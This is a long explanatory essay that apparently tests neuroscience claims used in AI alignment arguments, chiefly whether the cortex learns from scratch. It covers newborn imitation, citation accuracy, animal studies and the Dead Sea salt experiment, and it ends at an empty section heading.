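Readers can get very different answers about whether newborns imitate adults, depending on which source they read. In 1977 the psychologists Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that babies a few weeks old copied adults' gestures, such as sticking out the tongue. One of their experiments used six babies. Five years later, another team reported that babies copied facial expressions within days of birth.

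A baby can't see its own face, so to copy someone sticking out their tongue, it has to link what it sees to a movement it can only feel. Psychologists call this the correspondence problem. A newborn has had almost no time to learn the link, so if newborns do imitate, the link is probably inborn. That would count against the view that the cortex learns from scratch, unless the link is outside the cortex.

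Psychologists and neuroscientists relied a good deal on the finding that newborns imitate others. In *Does neonatal imitation exist?*, Davis, Redshaw and colleagues trace its use in theories of culture, unconscious mimicry and mirror neurons, which respond both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another monkey perform it. Byrnes has remarked that two respected books repeat the claim as if it were settled.

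Whether babies imitate adults wasn't settled, because they may stick out their tongues whenever something interests them. The psychologist Susan Jones found that four-week-olds did it more when they heard music, which is unlikely to be imitation. If a baby finds an adult's moving tongue more interesting than an adult's open mouth, it will stick out its own tongue more when it sees the moving tongue. This would look like imitation to a researcher who compared only those two gestures, so ruling out interest as the explanation requires many comparisons.

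Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues made those comparisons in *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans* (2016). They recruited 106 babies and tested them at 1, 3, 6 and 9 weeks. Each time, the babies saw or heard eleven things for a minute each: four facial gestures, two hand gestures, three sounds made by the experimenter, a spoon poking through a tube, and a box opening. The researchers counted how often the babies produced each of the six gestures and three sounds. They could then compare how often a baby stuck out its tongue when the experimenter did with how often it did so in response to the ten other things. After they excluded sessions in which babies slept or cried, 64 babies remained for the analysis across all four ages.

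The babies stuck out their tongues more often when they saw someone else do it than in response to the spoon, the box, the hand gestures or the sounds. But they did it about as often in response to an open mouth, a happy face or a sad face. Testing nine gestures at each of four ages allowed 36 possible tests of imitation. In 14 of them, babies made the gesture significantly more often in response to the same gesture than to at least one of the ten alternatives. There was no test in which they made it more often in response to the same gesture than to every one of the alternatives.

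Oostenbroek and colleagues also showed how earlier researchers could have found imitation. When they compared the tongue only with the open mouth, as many studies had, they found a significant effect at 1 week and at 9 weeks, but the effect disappeared at every age when they used the happy face instead. A general response to interesting faces doesn't explain all the results, since the babies responded less to the experimenter making sounds.

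Thirteen researchers who had worked on newborn imitation objected in *Re-examination of Oostenbroek et al. (2016)* (Meltzoff et al., 2017). They analysed the raw data differently and found that babies imitated tongue protrusion at all four ages. They have a point that the original test was demanding, because a real but modest effect could easily fail to reach significance against one of ten alternatives and would then count as no imitation. In reply, *Individual differences in neonatal "imitation" fail to predict early social cognitive behaviour* (2020) describes the new analysis as "statistically liberal" and devised after the fact. It also reports that the babies who seemed to imitate most as newborns didn't go on to show more of the early social behaviour that imitation is supposed to make possible.

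Davis and colleagues combined 336 results from 26 papers and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations in favour of imitation (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.96). Psychologists would normally call that a medium to large effect. But most individual results clustered around zero, and a few very large ones pulled the average up. Small, imprecise studies tended to have large positive effects, and there were no matching small studies with null or negative effects. This is what one would expect if researchers had run such studies but never published them.

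Davis and colleagues then tested thirteen differences in method that earlier reviewers had proposed as reasons for the conflicting results, including how long the adult modelled the gesture and how the baby was sitting or lying. None of the thirteen explained the variation, but the researchers' institution did. Six of the sixteen research groups consistently found imitation. Davis and colleagues leave open whether those six had an effective technique that nobody has recorded or made choices in collecting and analysing data that favoured the result they expected. They also note that over half of the studies didn't report whether the babies had seen the experimenter's face beforehand, which some researchers consider crucial.

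The same suspicion applies to the sceptics. All seven people who wrote the meta-analysis had also worked on the 2016 study, which supplied 225 of the 336 results. Byrnes's theory, too, is easier to defend if newborns don't imitate. The evidence is probably against newborn imitation as Meltzoff and Moore described it, but it isn't strong enough for either side to use as a decisive premise. Someone who read only the popular books, or only the abstract of the 1977 paper, wouldn't learn any of this. Even the first number in the meta-analysis is misleading without the pages that follow it.

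### How often papers misreport other papers

Findings can change when scientific papers cite them, as they can in popular books. Researchers study quotation errors by checking whether a cited source supports the sentence that cites it. In *Quotation Inaccuracy in Medicine*, Baethge and Jergas combined the results of such checks in medical journals, updating their 2015 meta-analysis. About 17% of the quotations were wrong, and roughly half of those were seriously wrong, meaning that the source contradicted the claim or didn't support it at all.

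Other estimates vary a good deal. According to the research notes in *Citation accuracy*, the 2015 meta-analysis, which covered 28 studies and 7,321 references, put the total error rate at 25.4% and the rate of serious errors at 11.9%. The drop from 25% to 17% doesn't necessarily mean that authors became more careful, because the newer analysis drew on a larger set of studies. *Quotation Errors in General Science Journals* (Smith and Cumberledge, 2020) also reports a 25% error rate, among 250 randomly chosen citations in leading journals. Pavlovic and colleagues (2021) found a much lower rate when they took 14 frequently cited papers and asked each one's first author to judge how others had cited it: 7.2% of 2,526 citations were inaccurate. Much of the difference may come from how strictly the checkers judged and which papers they chose.

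These are rates for specialists writing in refereed journals. Essays and forum posts by people outside the field are unlikely to be more accurate. Errors can build up when each writer relies on the previous one. If every retelling had a 17% chance of introducing an error, a claim would remain correct after three retellings about 57% of the time (0.83³ ≈ 0.57). For serious errors alone, at about 8% per retelling, the figure would be about 78%. A writer who goes back to the primary study avoids the errors introduced by earlier retellings.

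Some papers now cite work that doesn't exist. *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports on a check of 2.5 million papers that found fabricated references in nearly 3,000 biomedical papers, probably because their authors had used AI. The rate in 2025 was more than twelve times that in 2023. Maxim Topaz, one of the researchers, thinks the numbers are underestimates. Still, only about one paper in 900 was affected, so a reader is far more likely to find a real paper described wrongly. Fabricated references are also easier to catch, because the reader only has to search for the title.

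A claim can also become accepted without any single citation being badly wrong, as the neurologist Steven Greenberg showed in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009). He studied the claim that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, patients' muscles produce beta amyloid, a protein better known from Alzheimer's disease, and are damaged by it. He collected 242 papers that discussed the claim and mapped the 675 citations between them. Ten of the papers contained the most important early data. Four of these supported the claim, and six weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to the ten.

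Greenberg found that this happened in several ways. Authors left out unfavourable papers. They cited reviews and other papers that had no data on the question, which made the claim look better supported without adding any evidence. Some also cited hypotheses from earlier papers as if they were established facts. Eventually more than 220,000 chains of citation led to the claim, all of them depending on very little data. Greenberg studied one claim about one disease, so we can't infer from this case how common the problem is. But it shows that a reader can't measure the support for a claim by counting the papers that repeat it. Alignment writers who cite one another's posts about the brain could produce the same effect with a much smaller literature.

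### Why neuroscience persuades

Readers may also be less critical of a bad argument when it mentions the brain. Deena Weisberg and colleagues tested this in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008). They gave 81 adults with no training in neuroscience descriptions of psychological findings, each with either a good explanation or a bad one that merely restated the finding. Half of the explanations also included a phrase about brain scans or brain circuits that was irrelevant to the logic.

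On a scale from −3 to +3, the irrelevant phrase raised the average rating of bad explanations from about −0.7 to about +0.2, but made almost no difference to the good ones. Students in an introductory cognitive neuroscience course were also susceptible, even after a term of teaching. Experts were not misled, and they rated good explanations lower when these included irrelevant neuroscience. Most AI researchers who read about the brain probably have more in common with the students than with the experts.

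Later work has confirmed a smaller version of the effect, which is stronger for words than for pictures of brains. In *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (2013), Robert Michael and colleagues ran ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people and combined the results with earlier data. Adding a brain image to an article increased agreement with its conclusion by only about 0.07 of a point on a four-point scale. Bennett and McLaughlin's meta-analysis, *Neuroscience explanations really do satisfy* (2024), covered 60 experiments and found a small but reliable effect overall, with large differences between studies. The effect was stronger when people rated how satisfying an explanation was, or how well they felt they understood it, than when they judged how convincing it was.

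Emily Hopkins, Weisberg and Jordan Taylor found in 2016 that people also prefer explanations in other sciences when these include irrelevant information from a more fundamental field, such as chemistry in a biological explanation. The appeal of neuroscience may therefore not be specific to the brain. Explaining a value by circuits and dopamine has the same appeal, because it seems to describe the underlying process.

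A reader can guard against this by rewriting a passage without its neuroscience. In CHAI's example of friendship, a person's "reward center activates" when a friend smiles. Rewritten, the example is that people enjoy making their friends smile and become more likely to repeat whatever worked. This is almost the same claim, and anyone can check it by watching people. Mentioning a reward centre would add evidence only if someone had measured its activity and shown that it changed what the person later thought or did.

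## Testing one claim: does the cortex learn from scratch?

Pope and Turner rely on Byrnes for the claim that the cortex starts out randomly wired, and Byrnes argues for it in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2022; last revised January 2026). More precisely, he claims that the output of a part of the brain that learns from scratch helps the animal no more often than chance would until that part has learned something during the animal's lifetime. He compares such a part to an artificial neural network that starts with random connection strengths, and to a blank flash drive, which is useless until someone stores something on it. The claim, which he has narrowed slightly since 2022, covers the striatum and cerebellum as well as the cortex.

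The cortex could learn from scratch without the brain being a blank slate. Byrnes accepts that genes specify the rules for changing connections, the large-scale wiring between areas, and settings such as how fast each area learns and at what age. He writes that 50,000 parts of the cortex could have 50,000 different learning algorithms and every part would still learn from scratch. The claim also doesn't put nurture above nature. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognise good song from birth but has no instructions for producing it. The bird learns to sing by trial and error, yet people would rightly call its song innate.

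The claim is also narrower than the familiar idea that experience changes the brain. In mice, winning fights changes a circuit in the hypothalamus, and this change makes the animal more aggressive. Byrnes doesn't count this as learning from scratch, because the circuit has one inborn function and experience only strengthens or weakens it.

### What the rival views predict

Byrnes names evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker as likely opponents. They think evolution built specialised circuits, or modules, for particular problems. Others describe the cortex as pretrained by evolution, meaning that it learns but starts with useful settings. Byrnes also counts as opponents some researchers who discuss learning and innateness without distinguishing the cortex from the brainstem, though they haven't really taken a side.

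An observation favours one view over another only if that view makes it more likely:

odds after = odds before × P(observation if the claim is true) / P(observation if the rival is true)

If the observation is equally likely under both views, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, however impressive the observation is. The table shows roughly what to expect under each view.

| Observation | If the cortex learns from scratch | If evolution pretrained it | If it contains inborn modules |
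|---|---|---|---|
| The cortex gives useful output before any learning | Ruled out | Expected | Expected, at some age |
| The cortex controls little of what newborns do | Expected | Possible, if it matures late | Possible, if the modules mature late |
| An ability never develops without the relevant experience | Expected | Possible | Surprising, unless modules wither without use |
| An area for one sense can handle input from another | Expected | Possible, if both areas start out alike | Surprising |
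| Genetic differences affect the structure of the cortex | Expected | Expected | Expected |

Of the observations discussed here, only useful output from an untrained cortex would contradict any of the views. But Byrnes says minor exceptions wouldn't surprise him, so a single small one would not persuade him to give up the general picture.

### Is explanatory success a test?

Byrnes offers four kinds of support, and says the biggest source of his confidence is how much the claim explains. For years he has assumed that these parts of the brain learn from scratch, and tried to explain one fact after another about brains and behaviour on that basis. Because the assumption rules out many easy explanations, he would expect to have reached a dead end quickly if it were wrong, but he reports that it has "gone great".

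Fitting known facts can be a real test of a theory. By 1915, astronomers had known for over half a century that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein's theory gave the right amount of drift that year, and this counted strongly in its favour because it contained nothing he could adjust to fit the orbit.

Byrnes has more room to adjust his theory. When an animal does something useful without obvious teaching, he can attribute the behaviour to the brainstem, suppose that the animal learned it earlier than anyone noticed, or propose an inborn detector that trains a circuit elsewhere. Each explanation is probably right in some cases, but with all three available, the theory can accommodate almost any behaviour.

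How strongly Byrnes's success supports the claim depends on how likely he was to succeed if the claim is false. Suppose he had a 0.9 chance of finding satisfying explanations if the claim is true. With a 0.1 chance of doing so if it is false, a reader who started at even odds should be 90% confident in the claim. If Byrnes is inventive enough to have had a 0.6 chance even with a false claim, the reader should be only 60% confident. His remark about dead ends amounts to a guess that his chance of succeeding with a false claim was low.

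The experience of people with other assumptions suggests that it isn't very low. In the discussion below his essay *The heritability of human values*, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller says that analysing inborn adaptations by their function has been "extremely informative" about animals and humans in the 163 years since Darwin. Miller and Byrnes disagree about the cortex, but each finds that his own framework keeps producing good explanations, and each largely judges for himself whether they are good.

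Byrnes's record would be more informative if he had listed in advance the facts he would try to explain, and then counted the failures. He does publish some of his difficulties. For example, he titled a 2023 post *I'm confused about innate smell neuroanatomy*, and he mentions the olfactory bulb, which handles smell, as a possible exception to the claim.

### Newborns, and animals deprived of experience

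The claim leads to a riskier prediction about newborns. If the cortex is useless until it has learned, another part of the brain must produce anything useful a newborn does. Byrnes quotes Morton and Johnson (1991), who wrote that mechanisms beneath the cortex seemed to be mainly responsible for how newborns perceive and move. He also quotes Blumberg and Adolph (2023), who wrote that cortical control of the eyes, face, head and limbs is "absent at birth" and emerges slowly over the first year and beyond. They argue that researchers on early childhood have often credited the cortex with behaviour that comes from the brainstem.

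This is good evidence against the view that a newborn's cortex is already running inborn behaviour, but much weaker evidence against modules that mature later. Teeth and beards appear after birth without being learned. A cortical circuit could also develop on a genetic schedule, and from the outside the first year would look much the same as if the circuit were learning. Miller's essay makes a similar point about mate preferences, which genes can influence even though they don't show until puberty.

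Byrnes acknowledges that newborn behaviour is hard to interpret. Before an apparently inborn behaviour counts as evidence against his claim, a critic has to show that babies really do it (they may not really imitate, for example), that they haven't already learned it, and that the cortex is responsible. A three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds in which to learn, and Byrnes allows that learning may begin in the womb. These requirements are reasonable, but they make the claim harder to refute than the phrase "useless at birth" suggests.

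Depriving an animal of an experience is a better way to separate learning from maturation. The monkeys raised without seeing a face never developed face patches. If genes alone built these patches on a schedule, they should have appeared anyway. The monkeys' patches for other categories developed normally, so it is unlikely that a strange upbringing had simply damaged their vision.

But the monkeys might have started with circuits for faces and lost them through disuse. Experiments on kittens show why this is possible. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sewed one eye of newborn kittens shut for several months. Afterwards, the vast majority of the neurons they recorded in the visual cortex responded only to the other eye, and the kittens saw very badly with the reopened one. The same procedure had much less effect on adult cats.

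In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) argue that when one of a cat's eyes is closed, the open eye doesn't take over the closed eye's neurons, because most neurons in a normal cat's visual cortex already respond to both eyes. They cite later work in mice, where individual neurons shifted towards the open eye during the closure and shifted back after it ended. Lack of input can therefore suppress a response that the brain already had. To rule this out for face patches, researchers have to look before deprivation could have suppressed them. If monkeys had no face patches at birth and never developed any without seeing faces, it would be hard to argue that the patches are inborn or that they mature by themselves.

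### One algorithm for the whole cortex?

Byrnes's third argument starts from cortical uniformity, the hypothesis that every part of the cortex runs roughly the same algorithm. An adult's cortex handles vision, hearing, planning and language. A single learning algorithm could learn all of these if different areas received different data, much as engineers train one type of network on text, images or music. Byrnes can't see how a uniform cortex could do so many things without learning them.

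That inference seems reasonable, so most of the doubt is about whether the cortex is uniform. Byrnes acknowledges that opinions differ. A 2016 study identified 180 areas of human cortex, and the number of layers varies from three to six or more. He regards these variations as different settings of one algorithm. His best reason is that three-layered cortex shades gradually into six-layered cortex, whereas two unrelated algorithms would have no working versions in between.

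Experiments on ferrets offer a more direct test. Makin and Krakauer describe how researchers operated on ferrets on the first day of life and redirected fibres from the eye into the part of the thalamus that normally relays signals from the ears to the auditory cortex. In the adult ferrets, the auditory cortex responded to light. It contained patches of neurons that preferred edges at particular angles, as the visual cortex does. Its horizontal connections had also come to resemble those of the visual cortex, although the researchers had not touched the connections within the cortex.

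In a follow-up, researchers rewired one side of ferrets' brains and trained the animals to respond differently to lights and sounds. After the researchers destroyed the usual visual relay on that side, the ferrets could still identify lights, so the new route was sufficient for the task. When the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets largely lost the ability to detect lights on the affected side but could still detect sounds.

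If genes had wired the auditory cortex in detail for hearing, it should have been no use for seeing. The ferret results are therefore strong evidence against such specialised sensory modules. But they don't show that the auditory cortex began with nothing useful, because it and the visual cortex might start with similar circuitry that can pick out a signal from any of the senses. The original researchers thought so too, suggesting that primary sensory areas perform "certain similar, stereotypical operations on input regardless of modality".

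Makin and Krakauer agree. They say that cortex has reorganised only if it receives a new kind of input, performs a computation it doesn't normally perform, and uses both to guide behaviour. The ferrets only had to detect a light, which doesn't require neurons that prefer particular angles, so their behaviour didn't depend on the new computation. Makin and Krakauer also ask whether the experiment would have worked if the researchers had sent the signals to the prefrontal cortex, which lacks the features that the sensory areas share.

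They introduce their argument with an experiment on mice that distinguishes neurons taking on a new function from neurons strengthening a response they already had. Each whisker has its own small patch of cortex, called a barrel. Researchers destroyed one barrel by causing a small stroke, then recorded from the barrels around it. If neurons there had taken on a new function, more of them should have responded to the whisker that had lost its barrel. The number didn't rise above its original level. Instead, neurons that had responded to that whisker before the stroke began to respond more strongly, and only after the researchers plucked the other whiskers, which forced the mice to rely on it. These mice had already developed normally, so the result concerns recovery from damage more than how the cortex starts out.

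Makin and Krakauer conclude that a piece of cortex can't take on an arbitrary new function at any age. This conflicts with Byrnes's view less than it seems to, because he accepts that genes fix the large-scale wiring, which determines the data each area receives, and by uniformity he means something close to a computation that works on whatever input arrives. But Makin and Krakauer also say that genes largely determine the organisation of the cortex and that experience can only fine-tune it. Their example is the map of the body in the sensory and motor cortex, which is mostly in place by birth. If experience only fine-tunes the cortex, some areas must be useful before they have learned much, which conflicts with Byrnes's account.

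Byrnes points out that some infants recover fully from brain damage, and infers that human intelligence doesn't need all of the brain's inborn complexity. Makin and Krakauer emphasise instead that most babies who have a stroke around the time of birth develop lifelong disabilities. Some children do recover normal language, but they tend to use areas of the right hemisphere that match the damaged ones on the left, and those areas are also active during language in people with intact brains. A cortex in which any area could learn any task should recover better than this. But these strokes often destroy long-distance wiring as well, and even a very good learning algorithm wouldn't help without the right input.

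### Random wiring

The fourth argument is about what neuroscientists call pattern separation. In several parts of the brain, a great many small neurons called granule cells combine incoming signals in different ways, and cells further along can use whichever combinations turn out to be helpful. Byrnes thinks the combinations are random on a small scale, so that within a cluster of dozens of granule cells, chance determines which one connects to which nearby input. If so, the cells that receive the combinations have to learn useful settings, because what each combination means can't be predicted in advance.

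This argument has the strongest logic of the four, but the evidence that the wiring is random is incomplete. Byrnes notes that random wiring would work well and that genetically identical fruit flies have different connections in the equivalent cells, but he isn't sure whether the wiring is random in vertebrates.

He also argues that the genome is too small to specify the wiring. The human genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, or six billion bits. Divided among the cerebellum's 50 billion granule cells, that is about 0.12 bits per cell, less than the one bit needed for a single yes-or-no choice. Genes could still specify a regular pattern, though, just as a short program can print a very long table. Someone raised this objection in the discussion of Miller's essay, after Pope had argued from the size of the genome that people must learn most of what is in the brain.

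### A neuroscientist's objections

The most detailed criticism of the post came from a commenter called Jan. Jan's forum profile describes a PhD student in computational neuroscience at the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research in Frankfurt and links to Jan Hendrik Kirchner's accounts. According to the Foresight Institute's page *Jan Kirchner*, Kirchner studied synapse organisation and activity patterns in the developing visual cortex, and now does alignment research at Anthropic. Jan's objections about the visual cortex therefore come from a specialist. Jan conceded the argument about random wiring in the cerebellum and the fly, which were outside that expertise, but disputed it for the cortex.

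Jan began with cortical maps, in which neurons close together in the input layer of the sensory cortex tend to respond most to similar things. Such maps occur in species whose lineages split as much as 64 million years ago. Given these maps, random local wiring may make little difference to what the next neuron responds to. If a neuron takes ten inputs at random from a patch where every cell responds most to nearly vertical edges, it will too, whichever ten it gets. Evolution could therefore set up the next layer in advance.

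Jan added that the connections between those layers aren't random. They go to particular parts of the receiving neuron's branches, and neighbouring synapses tend to be active together. Jan acknowledged that learning might have produced this order from a random start. But researchers had also recorded from the visual cortex of animals whose eyelids they had sewn shut before the animals ever saw anything, and the neurons there were still selective for the angle of an edge. Jan also said that animals can more or less find their way around by the time their eyes open.

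Byrnes replied by asking whether that was true even without retinal waves, which are bursts of activity that sweep across the retina. Byrnes had suggested in the post that these waves might serve as fake sensory data for the cortex to learn from. Jan answered that blocking the waves harms the cortex about as much as being born without eyes. One type of mutant mouse still has retinal waves, but they are less coordinated. Its visual neurons respond abnormally, and it fails to follow moving stripes.

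The mutant mouse result probably supports Byrnes's view more than Jan's. The pattern of the waves should matter if the cortex is learning from it, whereas badly coordinated waves might have been enough if the cortex needed only some activity to stay healthy. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the mutation affects the whole animal and could disturb the visual system in other ways.

But if the cortex does learn from retinal waves, genes indirectly supply the training data. Selectivity for angles is then learned in Byrnes's sense but inherited in the sense most people care about. Jan pressed this point with an extreme case, a learning rule whose first step is to set every connection to its adult value. Byrnes would presumably not call that learning, since it uses no data. Retinal waves fall between Jan's example and a child learning to read, and Byrnes's definition leaves open how much of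 the data genes may control before the word "learning" becomes misleading.

The experiments with sewn eyelids don't refute the claim as Byrnes defines it either, because a neuron that prefers vertical edges isn't yet doing anything useful for the animal. Navigation is useful, but the brainstem also processes vision and might be responsible for it. Researchers could test this by removing the visual cortex just as the eyes open. If the animals then navigated much worse than untreated animals of the same age, and the cortex had had no retinal waves to learn from, that would be strong evidence against the claim.

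Jan also asked why evolution wouldn't have given the cortex a head start, since edges have been around for as long as eyes. Byrnes answered that random local wiring would make a head start impossible. That reply works only if the wiring is random, which is what they were disputing. But Jan's question doesn't show that the cortex has a head start, since evolution fails to produce many useful things. Jan had also called learning from scratch computationally intractable, but withdrew this after Byrnes pointed out that he had run such an algorithm on a laptop. Jan's revised view was that there is too much to learn in too little time without some advantage from evolution.

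Jan's most basic objection was that there is no moment at which the brain's initial wiring is complete and learning begins, because the brain is already active while it is growing and that activity changes its connections. Byrnes responded by restating the claim in terms of software, asking whether a program that does the same useful computations as the cortex, and for the same reasons, might look like a learning-from-scratch algorithm.

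Jan agreed that a software version of the cortex might learn from scratch, but remained unconvinced that the biological cortex starts out with no useful settings. The claim about software is enough for someone asking whether engineers could build a brain-like AI that learns from scratch. But Turner's argument that genes can't attach value to a concept such as death depends on the claim about real brains, which Jan didn't accept.

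### Heritability and Miller's critique

Miller challenges shard theory's assumption with evidence from genetics. He relies partly on a 2015 meta-analysis of twin studies, which covered 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins and found an average heritability of 0.49. He puts the heritability of political values at about 40%. He also lists studies that found heritable differences in structure throughout the cortex.

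Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within a particular population, that is due to genetic differences:

heritability = variance due to genetic differences / total variance

Suppose scores on a test of generosity have a variance of 100, of which 40 is due to genetic differences. The heritability is 0.4. If families and schools then became much more alike, and the rest of the variance fell from 60 to 10, the heritability would rise to 40/50, or 0.8, even though the genes' effects had not changed. A trait that is identical in everyone has no heritability, even if genes determine every detail of it.

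A heritability figure doesn't show how genes produce their effect. Turner used mathematical skill as an example. It is heritable, but our ancestors didn't need algebra, so we are unlikely to have evolved a circuit for it. Genes more likely influence how well certain areas of the cortex learn.

Miller's most specific evidence concerns myelin, the fatty insulation that speeds signals along nerve fibres. Its pattern across the cortex is heritable, and Miller writes that this "directly contradicts" shard theory's assumption. Turner replied that genes can influence which areas get insulated without hard-coding how to recognise a dog. In the discussion of *The heritability of human values*, Byrnes pointed out that shard theory assumes the cortex is *locally* random. He compared it to an image-recognition network whose designers decide which layers connect to which, but whose connection strengths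 are random until training begins.

Turner and Byrnes are right about this. Myelin insulation affects how quickly signals travel, but it doesn't by itself contain any knowledge of dogs or politics. Anyone who accepts inborn learning rules and large-scale wiring should expect heritable myelin just as much as someone who believes in modules, so finding it barely favors either view. Shard theory's wording caused some of the confusion, because "randomly initialized" is easy to read as a denial that genes affect the cortex at all. Pope admitted that he and Turner should have been clearer.

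Miller also objected that genes build spines and retinas without scanning them, so their inability to scan a finished brain for a concept doesn't show that they can't influence it. But a spine grows in the same place in everyone, and the dispute is about whether a learned concept also forms in the same place in every brain. Pope replied that proponents of shard theory accept that genes influence values and are asking which mechanisms genes can use.

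Miller's later comparison with lungs is more telling. Lungs don't grow properly without air of roughly the right composition and pressure, but nobody says that they learn their structure from the air. Genes don't need to specify what the environment reliably provides, and Miller thinks that calling the result "learned" discourages people from asking what it evolved to do. Retinal waves raise the same difficulty, though there the input comes from the animal's own body. Byrnes's bird example shows that the word needn't have this effect, since one can say that a bird learns its song and still ask why it evolved a taste for that song.

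To refute learning from scratch, Miller would need a useful behaviour that depends on the cortex and appears in an animal that has had no chance to learn it. Twin studies can't provide one, because twins have had years of experience before anyone asks them about politics. Turner has said the shard theory story about reward could survive without the assumption. But if the assumption proved false, Turner would begin to wonder what other complicated solutions evolution had found, and would put less weight on the story.

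## From rats and monkeys to people

Much of the evidence about how brains learn comes from other species, mainly because nobody could have done the experiments on kittens, ferrets and face-deprived monkeys with children. In an animal, a researcher can place an electrode beside a single neuron, destroy one structure, remove one gene, or control everything the animal sees and eats from birth. In people, researchers usually have to watch behaviour, scan the brain from outside, or give a drug that doctors already consider safe. Surgeons sometimes put electrodes into patients' brains as part of a treatment, and some of these patients also agree to take part in an experiment, but they are few and ill.

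Anyone who applies an animal result to people assumes that humans have a corresponding structure, that it does the same job, and that the animal's task is comparable to what they want to explain. Homology, the correspondence between structures that two species inherited from a common ancestor, supports only the first assumption. A bat's wing and a human arm are homologous but do different jobs. The third assumption is easy to overlook. *Cognitive Functions and Neurodevelopmental Disorders Involving the Prefrontal Cortex and Mediodorsal Thalamus* warns that the same mental operations could produce different behaviours in different species. It recommends looking for shared operations with tasks that suit each animal, instead of studying behaviours that merely look alike.

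### Do rats have a prefrontal cortex?

Writers who use the brain to explain planning or self-control usually mention the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead. A growing share of the research on it uses mice, so it matters what mice have there. In *What, If Anything, Is Rodent Prefrontal Cortex?*, Laubach, Amarante and colleagues (2018) show that researchers use the name for different areas, though they don't deny that rodents have a prefrontal cortex. People who study monkeys and humans mostly mean areas with a distinct layer of small granule cells, especially the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex on the upper outer side of the brain. Rodents lack those areas. People who study rodents mostly mean areas on the inner surface, between the two hemispheres, which primate researchers often call the anterior cingulate cortex.

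Researchers had good reasons to think that these inner areas serve the same function as the dorsolateral cortex. *Central Thalamic-Medial Prefrontal Control of Adaptive Responding in the Rat* reports that early experimenters found that damage there impaired rats on tasks that required a delay before responding, much as dorsolateral damage impairs monkeys. The rat areas also receive fibres from the mediodorsal nucleus of the thalamus, an input that anatomists had used to define prefrontal cortex.

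Later evidence weakened both reasons. As Laubach and colleagues recount, the nucleus also sends fibres to an area that moves the eyes, neck and jaws when stimulated, so the connection isn't unique to prefrontal cortex. The rats' memory problems were temporary, and rats with the damage did as well as others in a maze with many arms, which also tests memory for places. Several laboratories then searched rats for neurons like those in monkeys that keep firing while the animal remembers a location, and none found many. The rat neurons that did keep firing did so while the animal held down a lever or kept its body still.

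Some researchers still defend the comparison. *Comparative Overview of Visuospatial Working Memory in Monkeys and Rats* argues that part of the rat's frontal cortex resembles the monkey's lateral prefrontal cortex when the two are compared by long-distance connections instead of cell layers. *Primate homologs of mouse cortico-striatal circuits* reports growing agreement that the mouse infralimbic, prelimbic and cingulate areas match areas 25, 32 and 24 in humans and macaques. Matches for other areas remain in dispute.

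Laubach and colleagues also surveyed 38 researchers who had published on the prefrontal cortex. The prelimbic area is perhaps the most studied part of the rodent prefrontal cortex, and anatomists have long counted it as part of the anterior cingulate cortex. Only 8 of the 32 respondents who worked with rodents did the same. When asked whether it belongs to the upper or the lower part of the medial prefrontal cortex, 24 of 36 chose the upper part and 16 the lower, including six who chose both. The sample was small and self-selected. Still, if specialists disagree about which areas the names cover, an outsider can learn very little from the word "prefrontal" in the title of a mouse study. A writer who wants to use the result has to find out which area the researchers studied. A finding from the prelimbic area is better evidence about human area 32 than about the dorsolateral areas that are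 the main focus of the human literature on working memory.

### The Dead Sea salt experiment

The salt experiment Pope described on AXRP concerns taste and appetite, so it depends much less on disputed parts of the cortex. In Pope's version, the rats ended up rushing to a sprayer, but the original report, *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013), doesn't mention a sprayer.

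Robinson and Berridge implanted a thin tube in the mouth of each of twelve female rats. During training, a metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and then a pulse of salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, ran through the tube. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, signalled sugar solution, and a third lever signalled nothing. The solutions came whether or not the rats touched the levers. The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

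After at least 50 such pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic severe sodium deficiency. The next day they presented the levers without any solution. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it, and they pressed it more than ten times as often as on any earlier day. They had not tasted the solution since the injection, and every earlier taste had disgusted them. They were no more attracted to the sugar lever or the control lever than before. When the researchers delivered the salt solution later that day, the rats licked as they do for pleasant tastes. Five days later, with their sodium back to normal, the rats had lost most of their interest in the salt lever.

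Twelve rats is a small sample, but the change was large and appeared in essentially all of them. If each rat had been equally likely to move towards the lever or away from it, the chance of all twelve approaching it would have been 1 in 4,096. That calculation can't show whether male rats, other strains or other laboratories would give the same result. Testing that would take a replication across several laboratories.

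The brain measurements are weaker evidence. Robinson and Berridge divided 21 other rats among four conditions, so each group had only about five animals. They measured Fos, a protein that neurons make after they have been active. The combination of salt lever and salt need produced the largest increase in Fos in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum. Their abstract also lists the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, among the regions with elevated Fos, but the increase there was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). Fos shows only which neurons were active, and the researchers didn't silence any of them to see whether the lever lost its attraction.

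Robinson and Berridge explain the behaviour with a model that adds the body's present state to what the animal has learned. In simplified form:

Ṽ(s) = r + log κ + γV(s′)

Here Ṽ(s) is how attractive the lever is now, r is the value that past experience has attached to it, κ represents the state of the body and brain, and the last term covers later events. In the rat's state during training, κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the learned value is unchanged. Suppose that r is −2 and the last term is 0. The lever's value is then −2 in a normal rat, but if salt deficiency raises κ to 150, log κ is about 5 and the value rises to about +3.

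The formula describes the reversal, but a large enough κ could produce any reversal. The formula also doesn't explain the hardest part, which is how the rat's brain registered that this particular lever now signaled salt. The lever meant nothing to a rat before the experiment, and κ can't have raised the value of every lever in the cage, because the control lever stayed unattractive.

### What Byrnes made of it

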